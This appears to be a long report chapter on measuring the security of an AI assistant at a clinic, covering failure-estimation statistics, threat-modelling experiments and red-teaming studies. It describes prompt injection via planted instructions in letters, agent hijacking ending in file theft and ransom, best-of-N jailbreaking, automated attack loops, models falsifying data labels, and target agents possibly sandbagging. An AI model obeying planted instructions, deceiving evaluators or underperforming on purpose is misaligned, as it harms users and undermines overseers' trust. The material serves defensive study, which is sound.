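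Two formulas apply this idea. Let *n* be the number of inputs, *f*₁ the number of types seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice.

- The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, puts the chance that the next input shows a new type at *f*₁/*n*.
- The Chao1 estimator, from the ecologist Anne Chao, puts the number of types still unseen at about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). It is a lower bound.

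Suppose the clinic's testers generate 1,000 letters at random and sort the failures into 12 types. Six types appeared once, three appeared twice and three appeared more often. The chance that the next letter produces a new type of failure is about 6/1,000 = 0.6%, so the testers should expect to generate about 170 more letters before they see one. At least 36/6 = 6 types are still missing, so the testers have found at most two thirds of the types. Each missing type occurs in about one letter in a thousand or fewer.

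This result depends heavily on how the testers sort failures into types. If a colleague decides that two of the three pairs each contain two different failures, there are ten types seen once and one seen twice. The chance of something new rises only to 1%, but the estimate of missing types jumps from 6 to 100/2 = 50, from the same thousand letters. Böhme points to a similar problem in ecology, where a study asked experts whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee, and they were right only 60% of the time. Language model failures, unlike species, have no agreed taxonomy.

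Böhme's example is a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images, with a fuzzer called AFL. The types were paths through the program's code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. These counts give an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path, and an estimate of about 1,430 paths still to find. By the end of the week, AFL had found only 448 more, and the estimate of the total had fallen to 5,408. Chao1 is meant to be a lower bound, but the 12-hour estimate was far too high. The 24-hour estimate, about 5,200 in all, was slightly too low, as expected of a lower bound. In a wider trial on six programs, with ten 100-hour runs on each, Böhme found that the estimates had fairly little bias and improved as inputs accumulated.

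AFL never crashed the library. Böhme argues that any input that crashed it would belong to a type nobody had seen, so the 7 in a million chance that the next input is of a new type is also an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the same bound for any campaign that has exposed no error. The bound is valid but loose. By the rule of three, 63.6 million inputs without a crash limit the rate to about 5 in 100 million, which is about 150 times lower. Good-Turing is more useful for measuring how much of a system's behaviour nobody has seen yet.

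### What an adaptive attacker does to the estimates

Both estimators assume that the chance of drawing each type stays roughly the same throughout the test. An attacker who studies his failures changes those chances. If a letter laid out like an insurer's form partly succeeds, his next fifty letters will look like insurers' forms, and types that would have turned up once in 10,000 random letters may turn up every day.

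Fuzzers do something similar. AFL, for example, keeps the inputs that reached new code and varies them. In one campaign in Böhme's data, AFL had run 70.5% of the library's statements after ten minutes, and the forecast for the fifteenth minute was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling, and he expects this sort of bias to fade in a long campaign because discoveries slow down. But AFL follows a fixed procedure, and there is less reason to expect the bias to fade when a person with new ideas is writing the letters.

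The estimates also cover only inputs that the testers' method can produce. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. If the clinic's generator writes only typed letters in English, the estimates don't cover Welsh letters or instructions hidden in a scanned image, and an attacker can try those first.

Randomness in the model is easier to handle. Böhme requires that the same input always belong to the same type. A model that samples its words violates this, but he suggests treating the random choices as part of the input. In practice, the testers then count runs instead of letters. They should still follow ecologists' rule of thumb and forecast no further than a doubling of the sample, so a thousand runs can support a forecast about the next thousand at most.

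### One test per category

A tester with a threat tree can write a letter for every branch instead of waiting for each kind of failure to turn up by chance. This takes longer per test than using a generator, and *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) shows when the extra time is worthwhile.

Böhme and Paul divide all possible inputs into categories such that, within a category, either every input reveals the same error or none reveals any. A random tester draws inputs blindly, taking one unit of time for each, and often repeats a category. An idealised systematic tester tests each category exactly once, in random order, but each test takes *c* units of time because she has to analyse the program first. They measure progress by the share of all inputs that lie in categories already tested, and call this share the degree of confidence.

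With 100 categories of equal size and *c* = 2, the random tester leads at first. After 80 units of time she has covered 55% of the inputs, against 40% for the systematic tester. They draw level at 160 units and about 80%, and after that the random tester falls behind because most of her draws repeat old ground. How slow the systematic tester can afford to be therefore depends on how much confidence she wants. For a target *x* above about 63%, Böhme and Paul prove an approximate limit of

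*c* < 1 / (*ex*(1 − *x*)),

where *e* is 2.718. If her tests cost more than this, the random tester should get there first, whatever the program. The limit is about 4.1 for 90% confidence and about 37 for 99%. It is generous, too, because in their simulations the true break-even cost for 99% never exceeded 7. An analyst who needs ten minutes to write a letter that a generator can write in a second is 600 times slower, and so is well past it.

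Random testing does worse if the goal is to find errors and most of the categories are tiny. Böhme and Paul simulated 1,000 categories, a few of them huge and most very small, with 20 errors placed mainly in the small ones. After 10,000 tests, the random tester had found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors on average. Here the systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many. This case is closer to the clinic's problem, because an attacker doesn't care how rare his trick is among ordinary letters.

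Böhme and Paul also propose a hybrid, which starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing once the expected wait for a new category exceeds *c*. With 1,000 equal categories and *c* = 5, it switches after finding about 800 of them. Across their simulations, the hybrid did at least about as well as the better of the two pure strategies.

All these results rest on an assumption that Böhme and Paul state openly, namely that a test that failed once will always fail. For a language model, one test no longer settles a category. If the assistant obeys a certain kind of letter 2% of the time, a single letter of that kind will probably pass, and the tester needs 149 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Most of the advantage of being systematic disappears along with the assumption. Suppose there are again 100 categories, and the systematic tester divides her letters equally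 among them while the random tester sends the same number blindly:

| The failing category | Letters in total | Systematic tester finds the failure | Random tester finds the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails, 1 random letter in 100 | 100 | 100% | 63% |
| Fails 2% of the time, 1 random letter in 100 | 100 | 2% | 2% |
| Fails 2% of the time, 1 random letter in 100 | 15,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Fails 2% of the time, 1 random letter in 10,000 | 15,000 | 95% | 3% |

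In the two middle rows, the two methods perform almost equally before counting the analyst's time. The systematic tester does better when a category always fails, because repeating a test is then wasteful and the systematic tester never does it. But both testers have to repeat tests when the category fails only sometimes. The bottom row shows the remaining advantage of structure, which is that it directs tests to areas a generator rarely reaches.

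Böhme recounts that, long before language models, Duran and Ntafos gave each category its own probability of revealing an error and found that testers who sampled every category did only slightly better than testers who sampled at random. For random testing, a category that receives 1% of the inputs and fails 2% of the time is equivalent to a single failure with a probability of 0.02%, so the rule of three applies directly and about 15,000 tests are needed.

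### Failures too rare to test for

Two papers from 1993 examine how far testing can establish the reliability of software that keeps aircraft in the air. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a typical requirement of a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Observing a single failure would therefore take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure would be very weak evidence about the system's reliability, and Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

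Repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement does not avoid the need for long testing, because each remaining bug is rarer than the one before and somebody has to see it to repair it. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. At ten inputs a second, the expected wait for the 23rd bug alone is 340,000 years.

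Another shortcut is to build two versions that each fail rarely and multiply their failure rates. This works only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low rates. Testers could confirm it only by watching for joint failures, which are too rare to see. The clinic would have the same difficulty with an assistant and a checker built on the same model.

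Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise say that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that its makers usually don't rigorously demonstrate that they have met them. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalls that requirements of fewer than one failure in a billion hours prompted the 1993 paper. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

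Despite these arguments, testing can still be practical for a clinic, which needs much less reliability than an airline. To show with 95% confidence that a system will average less than one failure in *N* uses, testers need about 3*N* runs without a failure. The clinic sends 400 messages a day, or 1.46 million in ten years. If it wants fewer than one accidental leak a decade, it needs about 4.4 million clean runs. At ten seconds per run, a hundred copies of the assistant could finish in about five days. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can establish very low failure rates for a slow system if testers can run it much faster than it runs in use.

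The clinic faces different obstacles. A person or program has to judge 4.4 million outputs correctly, and if the judge misses one leak in ten, a clean result is weaker evidence against leaks. The test inputs also have to resemble the clinic's real work, and the clinic has to start testing again whenever the supplier provides a new model.

### A red team's success rate is not a rate of harm

Butler and Finelli explain that engineers who measure reliability by running a product until it fails do so under actual operating conditions, because they want to know how often it will fail for its users. Red-teamers instead choose inputs that they expect to cause failures. If they report a 2% success rate, that is the share of their own letters that worked. To estimate leaks per year from this rate, the clinic would need to know how many hostile letters arrive and how good they are.

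If the clinic receives 73,000 letters a year and one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, it gets about seven hostile letters a year. If those are no better than the red team's, the clinic should expect a leak roughly every seven years. But if one attacker finds a wording that works 90% of the time and posts it online, and the others copy it, the seven letters will cause six or seven leaks a year. The red team's report would have been the same in both cases. The number of hostile letters will probably rise too, because an attack that works attracts more attackers, whereas an aircraft's operating conditions don't get worse when somebody finds a weakness in its software.

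The success rate can also overstate the danger. A red team that succeeds half the time may rely on access that no outsider has, in which case the rate of actual harm could be close to zero.

The clinic can't get the answer from its ordinary traffic either. A million routine messages without a leak would put an upper limit of about 3 in a million on the accident rate. But if none of those messages came after a planted instruction, they are no evidence about the planted letter. Böhme points out that statistical claims hold for whichever distribution the tester sampled from, and he mentions work by Miller and colleagues on what to do when that distribution doesn't overlap with the one in use. The clinic can test for accidents by drawing cases from real requests and applying the rule of three, but it has no such distribution for attacks, because the attackers will choose their letters after the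 testing is over.

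## Experiments on analysts: how many threats structured analysis finds

In principle, an analyst can check whether a threat tree is complete for a given diagram and harm. To find out how close analysts come in practice, researchers give them a system to analyse and compare the threats they report with a reference list. Recall is the share of the reference list that the analysts found, and precision is the share of their reported threats that were correct.

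### Students with the catalogue in front of them

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured both figures for master's students in computer science who applied STRIDE, the checklist of six kinds of threat. The study included 57 students over three years. In the first two years, 41 of them worked in ten teams on a system for producing and selling digital newspapers. They had lectures on the method, about 50 pages of documentation and around ten days to do the work. Their diagrams averaged 14 elements, about the same size as the clinic's. The system had many threats to find because it had no logins, logging or encryption.

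The reference list came from the book the students were using, which contains 12 ready-made threat trees. Two of the researchers decided which leaves applied to the newspaper system. A team got credit for a leaf if it described one realistic example anywhere in its part of the system, so each team had about 60 threats to find. Counting each leaf separately at every element would have produced 214 threats for the average diagram.

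The average team found 21 threats and missed 39, and mean recall was 36%. Precision was much higher at 81%, with about five wrong threats per team. Recall varied widely. One team found 53 of its 55 threats, another found 8 of 60, and the median team found about 26%.

The assignment included the book's trees, so these students had the whole reference list. The study therefore measured how thoroughly people work through a list, and could not show whether they would think of a threat missing from it.

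Finding a correct threat took 33 minutes on average, not counting the time needed to write it up. At that pace, finding 60 threats would take 33 hours, but the teams spent roughly 12 hours searching. Lack of time can't fully explain the missed threats, because the teams that worked longer did not find more. The researchers did not notice any particular threat that teams kept forgetting, and they had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the students. In the denial-of-service category, where the tree has 20 leaves, teams overlooked almost three threats for each one they found.

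The students rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty. Scandariato and colleagues concluded from these ratings and the final exams that the students had no idea how many threats they had missed. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more threats.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version of the system to which they had added logins and access controls. Their diagrams were about three times as large. Recall was 31% and precision 76%, although only one researcher marked the reports this time. Before using STRIDE, all four teams had assumed that the system would identify its users somehow, even though the assignment told them to specify how. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and a way for customers to verify the publisher's site. The checklist may have prompted these additions, but the study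 had no comparison group, so a second look without any checklist might have helped as well.

### Changing the route through the diagram

STRIDE normally takes the elements one at a time. In a variant, the analyst visits each interaction instead, such as a command travelling from a gateway to a heater. This might be expected to catch more of the threats that involve several elements at once. Tuma and Scandariato compared the two versions in 2018 with 110 students, and Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45 students, who analysed a home monitoring system mostly in pairs. Their paper gives the averages for both:

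| | 2018, per element | 2018, per interaction | 2022, per element | 2022, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per team | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the variants on these measures. The replication also tested whether the variants were equally good, but couldn't show that they were. Mbaka and Tuma argue that their result contradicts the advice to leave the per-interaction version to experts, but a non-significant difference among 22 small teams is too little evidence to reject that advice.

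Recall would be more useful for choosing between them, but published accounts conflict on whether the original experiment found a significant difference in it. The 2022 paper reports that it did, while *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that it did not. Tuma is an author of all three papers. The replication can't resolve the conflict because the researchers did not count overlooked threats.

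The replication again shows how much analysts differ. The best team found ten correct threats, and two teams found none. Another team listed 70 threats, of which 7 were correct. Many of the wrong entries were categories missing a description, an assumption or both, which the training had warned against.

Two other experiments compared attack trees with misuse cases, written accounts of how somebody could abuse one of a system's functions. Scandariato and colleagues describe a study by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students tended to identify more threats with attack trees, though nobody checked whether those threats were correct. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports that Karpati and colleagues later saw a difference in the same direction in an industrial setting, but that it was not statistically significant.

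### Two teams of professionals

Tuma and colleagues observed seven people from the automotive industry, most of them experienced in threat analysis, as they analysed a phone app that updates vehicle software. One team of three used STRIDE and ranked the threats at the end. A team of four used eSTRIDE, which some of the researchers had developed. In eSTRIDE, analysts rank the system's assets first and then follow the most important ones through the diagram. Each team had six hours.

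The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. All of the eSTRIDE team's threats were correct, but only 12 of the STRIDE team's were. The other 15 could not be judged because the team had given neither a realistic attack nor a weakness that would allow one. One entry read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." In the recordings, the team agreed on this without discussing how anyone would do it. An analyst at the clinic who writes "the model could be tricked" also leaves out the attack and the weakness that would allow it.

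The researchers left the 15 vague entries out of the calculation, so both teams had a precision of 100%. Counting those entries as wrong would have lowered the STRIDE team's precision to 44%. Most of the 15 concerned low-priority threats. The eSTRIDE team had also discussed eight of them, and had generally worked out a possible attack and judged it infeasible. The length of a threat list is therefore a poor measure of how much a team found.

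The study had no reference list of threats, so it gives no figure for recall, but the overlap between the teams allows a rough estimate. Ecologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them appear in a second. Of the eSTRIDE team's 13 threats, 6 were also among the STRIDE team's 12 correct ones. If those 13 are a fair sample of all the threats, the STRIDE team found 6/13, or 46%, of the total, which is therefore 12 ÷ 0.46 = 26. The two teams together found 19, so both would have missed about seven.

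This calculation assumes that a threat found by one team was no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Both teams tend to find the obvious threats, which makes the estimate too low. The eSTRIDE team also deliberately skipped less important parts of the diagram, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. With numbers this small, the estimate supports only the conclusion that each team probably missed a good share of the threats, even though the analysts were professionals.

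The eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the STRIDE team found. This result is encouraging for methods that start from what matters most, but it compares only one team with another, and Tuma and colleagues acknowledge that it may depend on how well the team members worked together.

### Judging a list that already exists

Analysts also have to throw out threats that aren't real, and this becomes a larger part of the job when software produces the list. Mbaka and Tuma designed an experiment to find out whether a data flow diagram or advice from a language model helps. In a pilot, 41 master's students each judged 20 threats to two systems used in software development. Ten threats were real and ten were bogus. The researchers divided the students into four groups according to the help they received:

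| Help given | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, and random guessing would score 10 on it. The language model made the students more willing to accept threats, so they missed fewer real ones but accepted more bogus ones. The group with both forms of help did little better than random guessing. All the students with access to the model took its first answer. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and each group had only about ten students.

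In another pilot, *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (2024), ChatGPT judged bogus threats realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out, which points to one source of the errors. The diagrams did no better in a larger experiment with 98 students in two countries, *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025). Data flow diagrams had no significant effect on how well students told real threats from fabricated ones, though students who also had sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between components, considered the data flow diagrams more useful.

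Mbaka and Tuma registered their design in advance and planned to run the main experiment with practitioners. They do not appear to have published any results from it.

### Trees written by a language model

Automation is attractive because a program doesn't tire as it works through a long tree. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Amazon Web Services that builds attack trees from an application's source code. One language model agent reads the code and summarises its components, data flows and login mechanisms, and a second lists threats. Other agents then build trees for these threats in parallel, breaking each attacker's goal into steps joined by AND and OR.

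Next, a small text-comparison model matches every step to the most similar entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Another agent proposes defences. Ordinary programs check the form of each output, for example whether a threat refers to a component that exists. People can correct the work at three points.

Leo and colleagues tried this on seven sample applications, one of them a chatbot built on generative AI. They also gave the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole job in a single request. A panel of language models scored both sets of results between 0 and 1:

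| | ThreatForest | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Threat descriptions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matches to known techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Proposed defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest produced far more steps, but the single request did better on most measures of quality. A large number of steps isn't evidence of high recall, as the automotive team's 27 threats illustrate. ThreatForest wrote exactly 12 threats for every application, from travel booking to car manufacturing, so the number probably depends more on the generator than on the system being analysed. For the chatbot it produced only nine trees, so at least three of the 12 threats had no tree.

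The panel's scores also need some caution. Three raters from the same model family as the generator gave marks, which a fourth model could confirm or lower. The raters marked completeness, among other things, but had no reference list, so a threat that both the generator and the raters missed would not have lowered the score. A judge from a different model family came within one grade of the panel 97.6% of the time, but two raters choosing at random among the middle three of the five grades would come that close to each other 78% of the time. The judge and the panel gave exactly the same grade about half the time.

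ThreatForest also gives each step a probability of success. It calculates this partly from how closely the step's wording resembles the catalogue entry, and the panel considered only 29% of those matches defensible. Nobody attempts the attack, so a figure of 2% on one of these leaves would not mean that 2 in 100 letters had succeeded.

The generator is a language model system, so the same source code may yield different trees on different days. Leo and colleagues set nearly all the agents to always take the most probable token, but runs could still differ. An early difference then spreads, because each tree depends on the threat written before it. When they ran the pipeline a second time to measure its cost, the chatbot analysis stalled, though it had finished the first time. The quality scores all come from the first run, so they don't show whether a second set of trees would have contained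 the same attacks.

Anyone who uses such a generator can check this by running it several times and reducing each tree to its list of attacks. If two runs produce 12 attacks each and share eight, the ecologists' calculation gives an estimated total of 18, two more than the runs found between them. The real total is probably higher, because two runs of one model are likely to overlook the same things. Rewording the request may also change the results. Bhatia and colleagues (2025), cited by Leo and colleagues, found that how well language models identified threats in cloud systems varied substantially with the prompting strategy.

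A better test of a generator needs a list that neither the generator nor its raters produced. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes using applications deliberately built with known vulnerabilities, and compares ThreMoLIA, a threat modelling tool assisted by a language model, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool on two of them. Both tools receive only the architecture, the data flow diagrams and their descriptions. Each tool's score is the number of known vulnerabilities related to the threats it reports. This avoids the omissions and disagreements in experts' lists, but the builders of a test application choose which flaws to include, so a tool can score well and still miss kinds of flaw that they left out.

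### From newspapers to the clinic

No published study appears to have measured recall against a reference list for an application built on a language model. ThreatForest's chatbot had no such list. The healthcare exercise by von der Assen and colleagues comes closest, but nobody could confirm that its baseline was complete.

The students had trouble with long lists, and an analyst at the clinic would probably have the same trouble with the 52 candidates. The clinic's assistant has stores, flows and logins like any other software, and its diagram is as large as the ones on which the median team found a quarter of the threats. Because the teams' results differed, it may help to have two people work separately and then pool their lists. The overlap between the lists would also help the clinic estimate how many threats both people missed.

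The 36% doesn't carry over to AI systems, because it was measured against a catalogue of threats to conventional software. A catalogue written before language models doesn't include an assistant that obeys a sentence in a referral letter, so a student could find every listed threat, score 100% and still leave that path out of the tree. An analyst who uses the worst-case treatment and starts from the assistant's permissions would find the path quickly, but might get no credit for it.

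Researchers could build a deliberately vulnerable assistant and test analysts on it. They could list its paths fairly completely, but not its triggers, so the test would measure recall only for paths.

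## Experiments on AI systems: how red-teaming results depend on attempts and attackers

Two red teams can report very different success rates against the same model. Much of the difference comes from how many times each team repeats an attack and how closely it tailors its attacks to the model. Most experiments on these effects test prompt injection against agents, which are language models that, like the clinic's assistant, use tools to carry out tasks.

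### Twenty-five tries instead of one

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how repeated attempts affect the success of attacks on an AI agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used the AgentDojo benchmark and an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each scenario, the agent received an ordinary request from a user and, while working on it, came across data containing an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task.

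CAISI looked closely at five of these tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose to 80%.

If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost no attack would fail 25 times in a row. A fifth of them did, so the attacks' success rates must have differed, as with the two kinds of task in the earlier example. Both figures would result if, for example, a fifth of the attacks never worked and the rest worked 71% of the time. In that case, almost 80% of the attacks would succeed within five attempts, and the other 20 attempts would add almost nothing. But by the reasoning behind the rule of three, an attack that failed 25 times could still have a success rate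 as high as 11%.

The 57% average also gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand, so a clinic can't tell from it which attacks succeed most often or do the most damage. CAISI found that stealing the files rarely succeeded but would do far more damage, while getting the agent to run a malicious program was both serious and easy.

Developers have begun to report results for repeated attempts too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document published with the model in September 2026, gives results on 1,810 prompt injections collected by Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate fell from 27.0% against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, about a threefold improvement. In OpenAI's internal tests, which count single attempts, the success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about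 an eighteenfold improvement.

The two comparisons use different attacks, so their results need not agree. The internal attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train the model to resist injections. Gray Swan's attacks are probably less like the training attacks, so the smaller improvement measured with them is the safer guide to how the model would respond to an injection in a stranger's letter.

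The number of attempts needed to find a behaviour can differ between models. The same card reports a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. It would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance.

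### Forecasting the worst letter from a small sample

Testers can rarely run a popular system as many times as its users will. One way round this is to look for a regular pattern in how failures grow with the number of attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes and colleagues found such a pattern for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The share of forbidden requests that succeeded rose predictably with the number of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among individual requests, to predict how effective the best one in a large batch would be.

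Applied to the clinic's letters, their method has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of letters, say 1,000, of the same kind as those expected in use.
2. Estimate each letter's own success rate. Testers can run it many times and count, or they can calculate the probability of one particular harmful reply directly from the model's token probabilities, which is much cheaper.
3. Take the ten letters with the highest rates. Convert each rate *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of letters that score at least as high.
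4. Extend the line to the number of letters expected in use, and convert the score back into a success rate.

The double logarithm expresses a simple pattern. Suppose that one letter in 100 has a success rate of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least one in a thousand (10⁻³). The second group is ten times rarer, and its exponent is half as large. If the pattern continues, the best letter in 10,000 will have a rate of about 10^−1.5, or 3%, and the best in 100,000 a rate of 10^−0.75, or 18%. Testers who sent each of the 1,000 letters once would almost certainly have seen no leak.

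Böhme's rule of thumb was to forecast no further than a doubling of the sample, whereas this method goes a hundred times further or more. It can do so partly because each letter gives a probability rather than a pass or fail, so even letters that never leaked anything are informative. It also deals with one known kind of failure and does not estimate the kinds nobody has seen.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used several Claude models and generated 100,000 requests, so they could check each forecast against the true result. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the success rate of the most successful request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true rate 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

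Some misses were much larger and brought the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the requests instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. The line was most accurate at predicting what share of requests would work routinely. Its average error there was a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve's was in the thousands.

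Most of these trials counted only one exact harmful reply, although a model could word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the best request would work more than half the time.

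They also calculated the chance of at least one harmful reply when each request in a large batch is tried once. This chance can be high even if each request is unlikely to succeed by itself. A clinic that blocked every letter with a success rate above 1% could still lose a record if it received enough weaker ones.

Jones and colleagues assume that the requests a model receives in use come from the same source as the sample. They did not test what happens when this assumption fails, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their requests to the model. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the sample, still far fewer than the billions that popular models process each day.

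### Attacks written for the model under test

CAISI's tests show how much an attacker can gain by tailoring attacks to a model. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the known AgentDojo attacks much better than the previous version, and the strongest of them succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI then held a red-teaming exercise with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), to develop attacks for this model. The testers developed the new attacks on a random selection of tasks from one of AgentDojo's four environments, a simulated office, and measured their success on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

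Setting tasks aside matters because the team could otherwise have found wording that worked only on the examples it was working with. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments (travel, banking and a messaging service), although nobody had tailored them to those environments. CAISI concludes that a real attacker may succeed without detailed knowledge of the environment. An outsider could therefore practise on his own copy of a similar assistant before posting anything to the clinic.

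The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% measured how well it handled last year's attacks. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% calls for the same caution, because Gray Swan's attacks date from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, and nobody had adapted them to its weaknesses. OpenAI separately tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with automated attackers that read its answers and change strategy over several turns. Under OpenAI's scoring rule, the model passes only if it withstands every attack within the attacker's budget. Astra also did better than earlier models in this test, which used attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

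A public competition brings in more ideas than a single team has. CAISI, AISI, Gray Swan and several AI developers analysed one in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, or about 600 attempts per participant. These attacks are closer to what a widely used assistant will face after release, but the overall success rate is hard to interpret. A participant who fails 599 times and then finds a wording that works every time has a success rate of one in 600, even though a letter with that final wording is the one that threatens the clinic.

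The attacker can also be a model, and the result may depend on which model is used. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately adding a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol did not take over the network in any run, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A red team using Sol could have repeated its test many times and wrongly reported that the network was secure.

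AISI's result needs qualifying because no human defenders were watching the network and a router fault gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The runs were also long, and GPT-6 Astra's successes took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. An "attempt" can therefore be anything from a single letter to about two days' work.

### Agents that help to attack themselves

Automated red-teaming usually works in a loop. A program tries an attack, a language model explains why it failed, and a language model writes the next attempt. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) compared two options for each of the language model's tasks. One was a separate helper, and the other was the session that had just resisted the attack, which still has its instructions, tool results and reasoning in its context. Each comparison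 used the same underlying model for both options, so model ability couldn't explain the differences.

They ran the loop on simulated business applications, using Gemini 3.1 Pro in one agent framework (the program that passes text to the model and carries out its actions) and GPT-5.1 in two others. In direct misuse, the attacker is the user, and in indirect injection, the attack is hidden in outside data.

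| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Direct misuse | Indirect injection | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

The target was good at explaining its own resistance. When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from its session before asking for the explanation, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often. But the target was bad at writing the next attack. Refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8%, and even where it seldom refused, its attacks were weaker. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, but they don't claim to know why it happens.

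A tester who used only the last arrangement would report a success rate of 46.2% and might think the agents fairly robust, even though the rate was low partly because the attacker was reluctant. The 5.9-point gap between the first two arrangements is less certain, since the paper gives no margins of error. But the gap goes in the same direction for each framework and each kind of attack, and the same arrangement did best in a smaller trial with GPT-5.5.

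The best arrangement also gives the attacker unusual access. Unlike an outsider, the clinic's own testers can ask the assistant's session why their last letter failed, so their success rate would overstate an outsider's.

### The program around the model

This study tested GPT-5.1 in two frameworks, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the open-source OpenClaw. When asked to write attacks on itself, the model refused 3.6% of tasks in the Agents SDK and 84.0% in OpenClaw. Testing it in only one framework would therefore have given a very misleading estimate of how often it refuses in the other.

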